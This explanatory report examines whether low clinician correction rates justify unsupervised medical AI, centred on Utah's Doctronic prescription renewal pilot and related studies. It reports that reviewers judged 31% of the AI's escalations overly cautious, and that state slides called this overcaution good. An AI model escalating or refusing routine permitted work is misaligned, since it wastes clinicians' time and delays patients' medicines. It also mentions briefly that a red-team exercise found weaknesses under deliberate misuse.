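# Clinician correction rates as a safety measure for medical AI, and why a rate under 5% does not justify unsupervised use

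## What a correction rate is, and the argument from a low rate to unsupervised use

Clinical decision support software uses information about a patient to make a recommendation about their care, such as a likely diagnosis, a drug and dose, or a decision to renew a prescription. Early systems followed fixed rules, but many newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These can question a patient in ordinary language and prepare an order that needs only a signature. A clinician usually reads the recommendation and then accepts, changes or rejects it.

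The correction rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that clinicians change or reject. It is easy to collect because clinicians are already reviewing the cases and the software logs their decisions. At a rate of 5%, clinicians accept nineteen of every twenty recommendations unchanged, so a developer may reasonably question whether those nineteen needed review, and then propose that clinicians stop approving each case. The American College of Physicians (2026), the professional body for US specialists in internal medicine, objected to this inference in a letter about Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The College wrote that agreement between the AI and its physician reviewers does not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

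Low correction rates are fairly new in this field. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. A system that clinicians correct one time in twenty looks remarkable by comparison, but some of the contrast probably comes from who chooses first. Clinicians override a drug alert by carrying on with a choice they have already made, whereas an AI renewal arrives with the choice already made for them, and the easy course is to accept it.

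### One renewal, from patient to pharmacy

In this example, a 58-year-old woman has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for years, and her prescription has run out. The renewal process she goes through follows the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers renewals by Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant.

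She opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the old bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks that the name on it is hers. It then queries Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions in the US, in case another doctor has changed the dose since. It asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, new illnesses, and allergies. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change the treatment plan. A physician reads the recommendation, and the prescription goes to her pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can still refer the prescription to a Doctronic physician.

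Prescription renewals are less simple than they look. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. With lisinopril, the complication might be a rising potassium level, which the patient often cannot feel and so will not mention.

Escalation means that the AI system hands a case to a clinician instead of deciding it, for example when Surescripts shows a newer prescription at twice the dose. The Utah agreement also uses the word when a patient asks for a human or a pharmacist queries a prescription, but the word is clearer if kept for hand-offs that the AI system makes itself.

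Suppose instead that the software recommends a 90-day supply, but the physician notices that the patient has had no kidney test for two years, cuts the supply to 30 days and orders the test. The physician has made a correction, which means that a clinician changes or rejects an AI recommendation, before or after it takes effect.

Clinicians can review an AI's recommendations in three ways. In case-by-case review, a clinician approves each recommendation before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a clinician checks every recommendation afterwards. In sampled review, a clinician checks only a fraction of them afterwards. Utah's agreement sets out case-by-case review for the first 250 patients, retrospective review for the next 1,000, and then review of a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

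Unsupervised use means that a recommendation takes effect without a clinician approving that case. It would therefore start with patient 251 under Utah's plan, even though a physician would still read every file for the next thousand patients. Liu and Liu (2026) draw a boundary at the same point on their five-level scale of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. If a physician corrects the lisinopril renewal a week late, the woman will already have started taking the tablets.

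### Counting corrections

Concordance is the share of cases in which the clinician and the AI reach the same decision. It equals one minus the correction rate, provided that both counts cover the same cases. An invented set of 1,000 renewal requests shows how much hangs on that proviso. The AI escalates 300 of the requests. Of the other 700, it recommends renewing 600 and denying 100, and a clinician reviews every one with these results:

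| Clinician's response | AI recommended renewal | AI recommended denial |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 552 | 75 |
| Edited (for example, a shorter supply) | 12 | 0 |
| Asked for more information first | 30 | 0 |
| Refused or reversed | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 600 | 100 |

A developer might count only the renewals that clinicians edited or refused, which gives 12 + 6 = 18 corrections in 600 recommendations, or 3.0%. An auditor might count every response other than plain acceptance, for both renewals and denials, which gives 12 + 30 + 6 + 25 = 73 corrections in 700 recommendations, or 10.4%. Both rates come from the same work by the same clinicians, but only the first is below 5%.

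The denominator is the first thing to check in a published rate. If the developer divides the same 18 corrections by all 1,000 requests, the rate drops to 1.8%. But the AI made no recommendation in the 300 escalated cases, so there was nothing to correct, and including them only lowers the rate. Excluding them is better practice, but if the system escalates difficult cases, as a cautious system perhaps should, the rate will be low because it covers the easier requests. In the invented set, clinicians decided, queried or changed 373 of the 1,000 cases, which the 3% rate does not show.

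Requests for more information are the hardest item in the table to classify. Singh and colleagues give the clinician three possible responses (accept, modify or reject), and none of them covers asking the patient another question first. A physician who waits for a potassium result and then approves the renewal has not changed the prescription, but she has found the AI's history-taking insufficient to act on. Reviewers of real renewals have had this problem, and it affected the reported agreement rate. In Utah's pilot, agreement was 91% on the first physician's answer and 97% if a second physician's approval also counted, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

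Combining renewals and denials into a single rate hides the difference between them. Clinicians in the table accept 92% of the recommended renewals unchanged but only 75% of the denials. The combined figure is 89.6%, close to the rate for renewals because there are six times as many of them. The two mistakes also hurt patients in different ways, since a wrong renewal continues a drug that has become unsafe and a wrong denial leaves someone's blood pressure untreated. Utah requires Doctronic to report agreement on acceptances and on denials separately.

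The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed a similar problem with diagnostic tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that developers who compare a new test with an imperfect one publish the full table of results and two agreement figures, because a single overall figure can mislead. It also asks them to state how they calculated agreement, since the percentage depends on which test's results are the denominator. In the invented cases, a press release could give either 92.0% or 95.7% as "agreement with physicians". The first figure is the share of the 600 requests the AI would have renewed that clinicians renewed unchanged (552). The second is the share of the 577 requests clinicians renewed just as the patient asked (those 552 plus the 25 reversed denials) for which the AI had recommended renewal.

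An agreement rate also depends on what it compares. In the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, Doctronic reported comparing its system with board-certified clinicians over 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Both figures can be accurate, because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. A yes-or-no decision about a renewal is coarser still, and two parties can agree on it while assessing the patient quite differently.

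A correction rate also depends on whether the reviewers work for the developer, whether they are specialists, and how much time they have for each case. Physicians also disagree with one another, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, expects companies to publish the rate of disagreement between AI and human reviewers beside a measured rate of disagreement between humans. A 5% correction rate is poor if two physicians working separately differ on 2% of renewals. If they differ on 15%, then 5% is oddly low, because the reviewers would be agreeing with the software far more readily than with their colleagues.

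A correction rate may be low because the reviewers saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence should have led to doubt. A study can guard against this bias by having clinicians decide first and compare afterwards, but it then measures concordance between two independent judgements. Clinicians make corrections in response to a recommendation they can already see, so a correction rate from ordinary practice nearly always comes from reviewers who knew what the AI had proposed.

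Measuring whether the AI was right, rather than whether a reviewer accepted its output, requires a reference standard, which is an independent judgement or an outcome that settles the matter. The FDA guidance takes its definition from the reporting rules for diagnostic studies. They define the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition, applied without regard to the new test's result. An expert panel can serve as the standard if it sets its criteria independently of the new test's results. A physician approving renewals on a screen that already displays "renew, 90 days" does not meet the definition. Where no reference standard exists, FDA asks developers to describe their results in terms of agreement, not accuracy, because two tests "could agree and both be wrong."

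### The five premises

The usual argument is that clinicians changed only 3% of the AI's renewals, so the AI gets 97% of them right, so clinicians can stop approving each one. This argument has real force. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five counties in the state lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and refill paperwork reduces the time physicians have for patients. People who run out of medicine also come to harm. If review changes almost nothing, it takes up clinicians' scarce time and delays treatment for very little benefit.

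But the rate alone does not yield the conclusion. The argument needs five premises, and some of them are easy to assume without noticing:

1. A correction marks an AI error.
2. An uncorrected recommendation was right.
3. The errors that remain are few and mild enough, and clinicians have reviewed enough cases to show it.
4. What held under supervision will hold without it.
5. The resulting level of safety meets the standard for acting alone.

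Premises 1 and 2 convert a count of clinicians' actions into an estimate of the AI error rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that are wrong by a reference standard independent of the reviewing clinician. If the premises are false, they can bias this estimate in opposite directions.

Premise 1 fails whenever a clinician changes a sound recommendation. The false correction rate is the share of sound recommendations that clinicians change. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five kinds, several of which imply no fault in the AI. For example, a clinician may agree with a recommendation but have no time to counsel the patient that day, or the clinic's protocol may require a cardiologist's signature. Similarly, FDA says that a disagreement between tests does not show that the new one is wrong. To the extent that premise 1 fails, the AI is better than its correction rate suggests,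 and people who favour less review can fairly point this out.

Premise 2 fails whenever a wrong recommendation gets past the reviewer. The relevant measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong AI recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician, early in her career, who accepts 95% of the system's recommendations without critical evaluation. Her correction rate is 5%, and in a log her acceptances look identical to those of an experienced internist who has checked the patient's kidney function and potassium. A correction rate of 3% can come from an AI that errs in 3% of cases with perfect reviewers, or from one that errs in 10% of cases with reviewers who catch three errors in ten.

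These situations look the same in a record of corrections, because no one has independently checked the cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. FDA describes a partial remedy for diagnostic studies in which the reference standard is too costly to use on everyone. Investigators apply the standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimates for the cases they left out. This would be one of the most useful steps toward turning a correction rate into evidence of accuracy, and it does not require rereading every file.

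Premise 3 is about residual error, the error that still reaches patients after whatever review is in place. A percentage gives every correction the same weight, so cutting a 90-day supply to 60 counts as much as stopping a drug that is damaging the patient's kidneys. A rare and serious mistake may also not appear in a few hundred reviewed cases. Someone who accepts that the AI is wrong only 3% of the time therefore still has to ask which errors make up the 3%, and how well a sample of that size supports the figure.

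Premise 4 applies a result from supervised use to unsupervised use. Clinicians measured the rate while checking the software's output before it reached the pharmacy. Without that check, the errors they used to catch reach patients, along with the ones they used to miss. The software, the list of drugs and the mix of patients may also change later, when fewer people are in a position to notice.

Premise 5 is a different kind of claim because counting errors can't settle how safe is safe enough. Two people could accept the same error rate and still disagree about whether it is low enough. They might compare the AI with the average physician, with a careful physician, or with the care patients would get if nobody had time to renew their prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal refers to "clinical equivalency" with traditional care. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until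 there is independently validated evidence, including evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

### Is 5% an official pass mark?

The 5% figure is a round number that makes the argument easy to state and sounds small. Utah has published stricter pass marks for Legion, a company whose AI renews maintenance psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of its two renewal pilots, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000, after which the company moves to monthly random samples. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first batch and 9 in the second, while a correction rate under 5% would allow up to 12 and 49.

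These thresholds apply to a single agreement and are not a general rule in Utah. Doctronic's agreement lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark but gives no percentage. Under the process the state describes for healthcare companies, they must disclose which benchmark results triggered each move to lighter review, but the required level is left to negotiation.

US federal law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which functions qualify. The relevant criterion, as reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. This criterion concerns what the clinician can examine. It does not specify how often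 she should disagree, and it presupposes that a clinician is there to review the recommendations.

In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) found no clear standardised approach to monitoring the safety of clinical AI tools. They accept that not every output needs human review, warn that such review is "not foolproof" because of automation bias, and leave each health system to set safety thresholds for the tools it deploys. A hospital that chooses a 5% threshold therefore has to justify that number itself.

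## Utah's prescription renewal pilot: one set of reviews, several correction rates

The correction rate in Doctronic's Utah renewal pilot varies widely depending on what counts as a correction. Company physicians reviewed one set of AI recommendations, and their answers give a rate of 3% or 9%, or about 15% if unnecessary escalations also count as disagreements. Only the 3% rate would pass a 5% threshold, and it is the rate implied by the 97% agreement that Doctronic cites publicly.

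### The terms of the pilot

The pilot runs in what Utah calls a regulatory sandbox, where the state agrees not to enforce certain rules while a company tests a new service. Doctronic and state officials signed the twelve-month agreement in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a renewal costs the patient $4. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, so one agreement rate combines renewals with very different risks.

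In the first two of the pilot's three phases, physicians review every renewal. They do this before the renewal goes out for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, physicians are supposed to assess the AI's history-taking, its screening for drug interactions and its clinical reasoning, as well as whether the renewal was appropriate. A concordance rate reduces these judgments to one yes or no per renewal. A physician who thinks the AI took a poor history, but would have renewed the drug anyway, presumably counts as agreeing.

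Press accounts describe the first phase differently from the signed agreement, which counts 250 patients. Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, reports 250 requests, and Nonalgorithmic reports 250 requests in each group of medicines. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health. If those are the groups, phase one could last for 2,250 requests or more. The Office's director can amend the company's proposal in writing, so the rule may have changed since the signing.

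Besides the concordance rate, Doctronic must report in every phase the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The later phases add requests for a human from patients and pharmacists, then patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no numerical target for any of these measures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the state approves a company's safety benchmarks before signing an agreement and publishes them so that the public can see the standard. The public can see what Doctronic will measure but cannot tell whether 91% meets the standard.

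Drug Topics reported that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even in the phases when the AI decides alone. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being named on a renewal, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A physician's name on a phase-three prescription is therefore not evidence that a physician agreed with it, and anyone calculating concordance later will need the review records.

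### The earlier figure of 99%

Doctronic had a much higher figure before the pilot began, with 99.2% agreement on treatment plans across 500 urgent-care encounters. The AI's and clinician's plans differed in only 4 encounters, but their top diagnoses differed in about 95. In roughly 90 encounters, they named different conditions but agreed on treatment. Doctronic's co-founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are among the study's authors.

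News reports later applied the figure to a different task. At launch, Deseret News reported that the system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, which is close to what the study measured. By late April, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) cited the state's Department of Commerce as saying that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. But the study covered people seeking urgent care. Choosing a treatment for a new sore throat is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days, which may be dangerous if nobody has ordered a necessary blood test. When physicians reviewed actual renewals, they agreed with 91%.

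### What the first reviews found

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. The agreement rates of 91% on a first reading and 97% after a second apply only to the recommended renewals. Reviewers judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. Scaling the percentages up to 1,000 requests makes them easier to compare, though it adds no evidence. The AI would recommend 720 renewals and escalate 280 requests. The first physician would dispute about 65 of the renewals, and after the second reading about 22 would still lack any physician's approval. About 87 of the escalations would be unnecessary in the reviewers' opinion. Those few numbers yield at least six rates:

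| What counts as a disagreement | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals that neither physician approved (22) | All requests (1,000) | 2.2% |
| Renewals that neither physician approved (22) | Recommended renewals (720) | 3% |
| Renewals that the first physician disputed (65) | All requests (1,000) | 6.5% |
| Renewals that the first physician disputed (65) | Recommended renewals (720) | 9% |
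| Renewals that neither physician approved, plus overly cautious escalations (108) | All requests (1,000) | 10.8% |
| Renewals that the first physician disputed, plus overly cautious escalations (152) | All requests (1,000) | 15.2% |

The 9% is the closest to an ordinary correction rate, because it is based on physicians' first reviews of the AI's recommendations. It may be slightly too high, since some first reviewers wanted more information before deciding, and a stricter definition of a correction would exclude those cases. The 15% (0.72 × 0.09 + 0.28 × 0.31) measures how often physicians would have handled a request differently, which helps show how well the AI sorts easy requests from hard ones. It is not strictly a correction rate, because the AI makes no recommendation in cases it escalates.

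Doctronic can reasonably reply that more than half of the 15% were requests the AI passed to a human unnecessarily. Those referrals take up a physician's time and may delay the patient's tablets, but they are much less dangerous than a bad renewal. State officials made a similar point in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which described the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good".

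But overcaution in the escalations does not offset the disputed renewals, because a patient whose renewal should have waited for a kidney test is not helped by someone else's needless escalation. In the scaled-up figures, the reviewers found the AI too cautious about 87 times, and about 65 times it recommended a renewal that the first physician did not support. These disputed renewals also matter most for unsupervised use, because escalated requests would still go to a physician in every phase, while recommended renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

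In the same results, physicians considered 69% of the escalations justified, which is about 193 of every 1,000 requests. Adding the 65 disputed renewals gives 258, so around a quarter of all requests needed a physician's judgement, at least in the first reviewer's opinion. The "97% agreement" figure doesn't show this. Recognising most of the hard cases is useful, so the result doesn't count against the AI, but the case for dropping review covers only part of the work.

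### Why a second reader can only raise agreement

The difference between 91% and 97% comes entirely from which cases the second physician read. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, and the first physician approves 910 and disputes 90. A second physician reads only those 90 and approves 60. Counting her approvals as agreement with the AI gives 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. If she approved none, the figure would stay at 91%. She could not lower it, because she never sees the 910 renewals the first physician approved.

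If *a* is the first physician's agreement rate and *s* is the share of disputed renewals that the second physician approves, the final agreement rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, which is never below *a*. In Utah, *a* was 0.91 and the final rate was 0.97, so *s* was about two thirds. Settling the 90 disputes by coin toss would have raised agreement to about 95.5% and brought the correction rate below 5%, but the tosses would have provided no information about the AI.

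Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this procedure discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, runs a third test on the samples where the two disagree, and revises the results to match the third test. Both of the first two tests may have been wrong on samples where they agreed, but the laboratory leaves those results unchanged. FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests warns developers not to calculate accuracy or agreement from results revised this way.

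The bias is easier to see if the second physician reads everything. Suppose she again approves 60 of the 90 disputed renewals but also objects to 5%, or about 46, of the 910 that her colleague approved. She then agrees with the AI on 924 of the 1,000 renewals, or 92.4%. At least one of the two physicians would sign 970 renewals, which is the 97%. A cautious regulator might be more interested in the share that both would sign, which is 864 renewals, or 86.4%, in this invented case. That share cannot be calculated if the second physician reads only the disputes.

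Doctronic's 500-encounter study included a similar step. Experts reviewed the encounters in which the AI's and the clinician's diagnoses differed, and judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them. This is a sensible way to check whether the clinician was wrong in some of the disagreements, but such a review can't detect cases in which both made the same wrong diagnosis.

Utah's second opinions are still useful. A second physician sided with the AI on two thirds of the disputed renewals, so many of the first physician's objections were probably matters of individual judgement, and counting all 9% as AI errors would be unfair. This evidence is weaker if the second physician could see the AI's recommendation before deciding. The state could report 91% as the agreement rate and use the second readings to sort the disagreements by type. It could also correct the bias of rereading only disputed renewals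 by giving the second physician a random sample of approved ones, as FDA suggests for diagnostic studies.

The state's slides also describe reviewers as agreeing with the AI "as often as they agree with each other", a comparison that helps Doctronic more than the 97% does. If physicians reading the same renewals would differ about 9% of the time, one would expect a 9% correction rate even for a competent colleague. Establishing this would require two physicians to independently read the same ordinary cases, including ones that the first approved. The disputed renewals can't establish it. The second physician sided with the first on only about a third of them, a rate that reflects how the reviewers selected the cases and is little evidence of how often physicians differ in general.

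### Who the reviewers were and how serious the disagreements were

The physicians behind the 91% figure worked for Doctronic, Fierce Healthcare reported. They know the software and the program's rules, and they had read every renewal. But their employer's plan to reduce review depends on their agreeing with the software, and disagreeing with their own company's AI is awkward even for careful, honest physicians. Utah's Office of AI Policy began an independent review, evidently because the state saw this problem.

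Doctronic itself also rated the seriousness of disagreements between its system and the supervising clinicians, using a published scale for medical risk. The ratings were "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", according to an update the state posted about three months after launch in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the state said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance.

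These ratings are encouraging but limited. In the first phase, a physician had to authorise each prescription, so a serious mistake that the physician caught would not have become an incident. Ratings of the disagreements also leave out any renewal that the AI and the physician both misjudged. According to the same update, an outside red-team exercise, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse.

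According to the slides, officials responded to the early reviews by removing one drug from the list, clarifying how the system should handle certain others, and planning outside validation of the company's data. A pilot is supposed to produce changes like these, but they make the first results harder to use because the 91% applies to an earlier drug list and earlier rules.

### The dispute with the state's doctors

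Utah's Medical Licensing Board had no part in setting up the pilot, although under the agreement it was supposed to receive the benchmarking results. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news in January. Perrone also reported that the five people overseeing the program were AI specialists and that none was a doctor. In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program at once. Eleven members supported the request, citing the risk of automatically renewing drugs that have side effects or interact with other medicines.

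In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. It described the agreement as "a controlled test", pointed out that the state could cancel it if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the concordance rates. Pavelle made a similar case to Axios, citing physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase and continued involvement afterwards.

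This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it is less convincing about the later phases, which critics objected to most. The state's power to cancel depends on benchmarks that the agreement doesn't quantify, and the board would be examining concordance rates from the company's own physicians. The American College of Physicians accepted that the current phase included physician review, but still raised "significant concerns" about the plan to send renewals out without a physician's sign-off. In its June letter, it opposed approvals without "contemporaneous physician review and accountability".

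Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, questioned whether renewals are routine. It argued in a letter to the state that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory work is overdue, or whether a newly added drug interacts with the old one. Doctronic, by contrast, argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no patient contact or by working through a standard set of questions. Each description is probably accurate for some patients. The disagreement is partly about whether current practice is good enough to copy, which a high agreement rate between the AI and practising physicians can't show.

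Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Under the agreement, the AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but a patient may misremember or may not know that a test was due. If the reviewing physician also sees only the patient's answers, both may approve the same unsafe renewal, which the log will record as agreement.

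In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It compared the benefits with the information that clinicians across the country usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. The state's slides to the licensing board later listed improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

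### Where the pilot stands

The newest data cover January to September 2026. Doctronic reported them to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them in October. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or under 26%. In the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. A different denominator seems a more likely explanation for the gap than the AI becoming much more cautious. The 2,317 requests might include some that patients abandoned, or that failed when the software checked the patient's identity or the bottle's label.

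In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If the right denominator is completed renewals, of which there were fewer than 600, the rate is at least 2.2%. As a share of all 2,317 requests, it is 0.6%. The higher rate is roughly in line with the 3% from the first five months, so the newer data do not suggest that the AI became much better or worse. They do show that some disagreements that remained after a second reading raised safety concerns, which is not apparent from the headline figure of 97% agreement.

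The independent review was at an early stage when Nonalgorithmic described it in November. Ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, were examining Doctronic's figures. Their results should be more informative than another month of company reviews, particularly if the clinicians read some of the renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved.

The original twelve months ended in October 2026, counting from the signatures. The agreement allows one extension of up to twelve more months, which could last until October 2027. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running under a sandbox agreement, so the state has presumably extended it, unless officials count the year from the January announcement.

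In July, physicians were still reviewing every refill, and Perrone reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated ones. It is unclear whether it has done so, and therefore whether anyone in Utah has received a renewal that no physician saw first. The answer depends on what phase one covers. If it covers 250 patients, it probably ended by September, with nearly 600 renewals completed. If it covers 250 requests in each group of medicines, most groups may still be in it.

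In October the state approved three more healthcare pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. The slides for the licensing board mention about 40 further proposals, and officials asked the board to help evaluate them.

On November 24 the Office posted draft legislation for 2027 that would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses each patient's case in advance and is free to change or reject what the AI proposes. By Nonalgorithmic's account, neither sampled checks nor checks made afterwards would qualify. Doctronic's second and third phases use those forms of review, so the company could continue them only under a sandbox agreement. A review also would not qualify if the clinician was overloaded, rushed or missing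 facts needed to judge the case. That condition would apply to phase one as well, and a 91% or 97% agreement rate does not show whether Doctronic's physicians met it.

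## When a correction does not mean the AI was wrong

The first premise in the argument for unsupervised use is that a correction marks an AI error. In Utah, the second physician sided with the AI on about two thirds of the disputed renewals, which casts doubt on that premise. To test it properly, someone has to review the disputed cases and judge who was right. Researchers have done this for drug-safety alerts since the early 2000s, and more recently for AI advice in a US telehealth clinic and in Kenyan primary care.

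### Overridden drug alerts

Electronic prescribing systems check each order against the patient's record and warn of allergies, interactions with other drugs, or doses too high for failing kidneys. The clinician can change the order or override the alert. *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) examined 3,481 consecutive alerts at five practices. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%, and put the rate in the 2003 study at about 91%.

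An override rate of 91% could mean that the alerts were nearly worthless, or that physicians were ignoring good warnings. To find out which, pharmacists and physicians reviewed patients' charts and judged the overrides against criteria based on guidelines. Depending on the study, they considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. They approved most overrides of allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For interaction alerts, they approved between 0% and 95% of overrides.

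In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. Reviewers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 heaviest overriders and found 68.2% of them appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and reviewers found only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Most of the sampled overrides were therefore appropriate in the first study but not in the second, a difference that can't be inferred from the override rates.

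An inappropriate override is a false correction, because the clinician has rejected a sound warning. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm from drugs, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

A clinician may appropriately override an alert that was correct. Among the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding interaction alerts were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended". These clinicians kept the prescription and said they would follow the advice, but the software still recorded an override. In a survey by Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (*Clinicians’ Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, 2009), 63% of clinicians said that in the previous month they had responded to alerts in ways other than stopping or changing the prescription.

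Newer work finds similar override rates. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and that rates have stayed high for twenty years. Poor alerts may explain much of this. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, researchers reviewed 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts clinicians often overrode, so the percentage is probably lower than for alerts in general. But premise 1 is nearly true in that sample, because a clinician who refused an alert was usually refusing one that wasn't clinically relevant.

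### Disagreement in virtual urgent care

A closer parallel to AI prescription renewals is the system that the technology company K Health runs with the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat before a video visit. The software combines their answers with their medical records, then suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals to the physician.

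In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues compared the software's suggestions with physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from the summer of 2024. They counted a visit as agreement only if the AI and the physician chose the same group of diagnoses, the same drug and dose, the same tests and the same referrals. By this strict rule, the two agreed in 262 visits (56.8%) and disagreed in 199 (43.2%).

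Four experienced physicians then adjudicated all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements, and the researchers weighted the scores to represent the full set of visits. This is close to the remedy that FDA describes for diagnostic tests. At least two physicians scored each case on a four-point scale from optimal to potentially harmful.

| Adjudicators' rating | AI | Treating physician |
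|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The adjudicators scored both sides equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI higher in 20.8% and the physician higher in 11.3%. They rated the AI's advice inadequate or potentially harmful in 13.9% of visits, about a third of the 43.2% that premise 1 would count as AI errors. They preferred the physician in the equivalent of 52 visits, so even if all of those were disagreements, the physician had the better answer in only about a quarter of the 199 disagreements.

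Readers have good reasons to distrust the comparison between AI and physicians. K Health paid for the study, and its employees adjudicated the results. In a critique published in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, Shahriar points out that eight employees were authors and that the adjudicators knew which advice came from the AI. The visits all came from one clinic and covered simple complaints, mostly coughs, sore throats and urinary symptoms. The researchers also left out 133 of 639 otherwise usable visits because the software had withheld its advice when its confidence was low, but they made no similar allowance for physicians.

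Shahriar objects that the adjudicators often disagreed with each other. In 114 of the 199 disputed visits, the first two adjudicators' scores differed by at least two points on the four-point scale, so a third joined them. The scale also defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, which probably favours software built partly from guidelines. Nobody followed the patients afterwards, so there are no outcomes to settle the disputes.

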